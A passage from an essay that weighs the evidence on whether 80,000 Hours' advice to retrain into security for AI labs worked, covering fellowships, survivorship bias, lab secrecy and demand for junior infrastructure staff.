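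A research stream at MATS could eventually produce better evidence. Its mentor, Keri Warr, is the technical lead of Anthropic's infrastructure security engineering team, and wants fellows who will accept less glamorous projects to do work that matters within 12 months. They must have some experience in software engineering, security and machine learning, and preferably a lot in two of them. A strong engineer with a little security practice could therefore get in. Since Warr knows what the work at a lab involves, it would be useful to learn how such engineers compare with fellows who arrive with years of security experience. Neither this stream nor the *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, which is for experienced professionals, seems to have published outcomes for its security fellows.

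### Who gets heard

People who succeed are much easier to find than people who don't. Ladish spoke at a conference, DasSarma gave a long interview, and Clinton has speaker biographies, all because they had held interesting jobs. An engineer who retrained, applied to four labs without success and stayed at a bank has little reason to write about it, and conference organisers are unlikely to invite them.

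If three people who followed the advice later gave talks about their work at AI labs, an outsider could not tell from the talks whether 20 people had followed it or 500. The advice would look excellent if the number were 20 and poor if it were 500. The talks show that it is possible to get such a job, but judging how likely it is also requires knowing how many people followed the advice.

Secrecy hides some of the successes as well. Taymon may have gone back to ordinary software engineering after six months, or may now be guarding model weights under a nondisclosure agreement. The public stories could therefore understate how many people succeeded and still make success look more likely than it is for those who try.

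The labs could clear up much of this, but they have commercial and security reasons not to describe their defenders in detail. Anthropic's guide for applicants describes what each security team does and how the company tests engineers, with coding and system design exercises and a discussion of an earlier project, but it doesn't say where existing staff came from. An outsider could learn part of the answer from online career profiles, much as Revelio Labs did for counterintelligence hiring, though profiles rarely show why somebody changed jobs. 80,000 Hours could find out more by writing to the people who left their names in 2019 and publishing the totals.

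There is least evidence on whether beginners were useful. There is no well-documented public case of someone who entered security without professional experience because of the advice and went on to protect an AI lab. Someone who started in 2019 has had time to do this, so the lack of a known example is slight evidence against the advice. It would be stronger evidence if many people had tried. Karnofsky complained in 2023 that the community had neglected security, which suggests that few did, and those who started after hearing him would still be in training.

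Junior work, such as closing a former employee's account on time, is also hardly noticed when it goes well. The best direct evidence of demand for juniors is a 2022 remark by DasSarma about Hofvarpnir Studios, a non-profit that DasSarma co-founded to provide computing power to academic AI safety researchers. It was specifically looking for a junior person to help run its computers, because both founders had full-time jobs elsewhere. DasSarma thought Anthropic easily had room for another four or five people who already knew something about such work, but found it hard to say how many juniors the company could take. These were infrastructure jobs, and security was only one part of them.

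80,000 Hours now prefers experienced candidates, but its reasons don't include how people who took its earlier advice fared, so the change doesn't show that those newcomers failed. Some of the few dozen people on Anthropic's team by early 2024 may have been juniors whom Clinton trained on the job, as he had trained engineers at Google, but Anthropic hasn't published their backgrounds.
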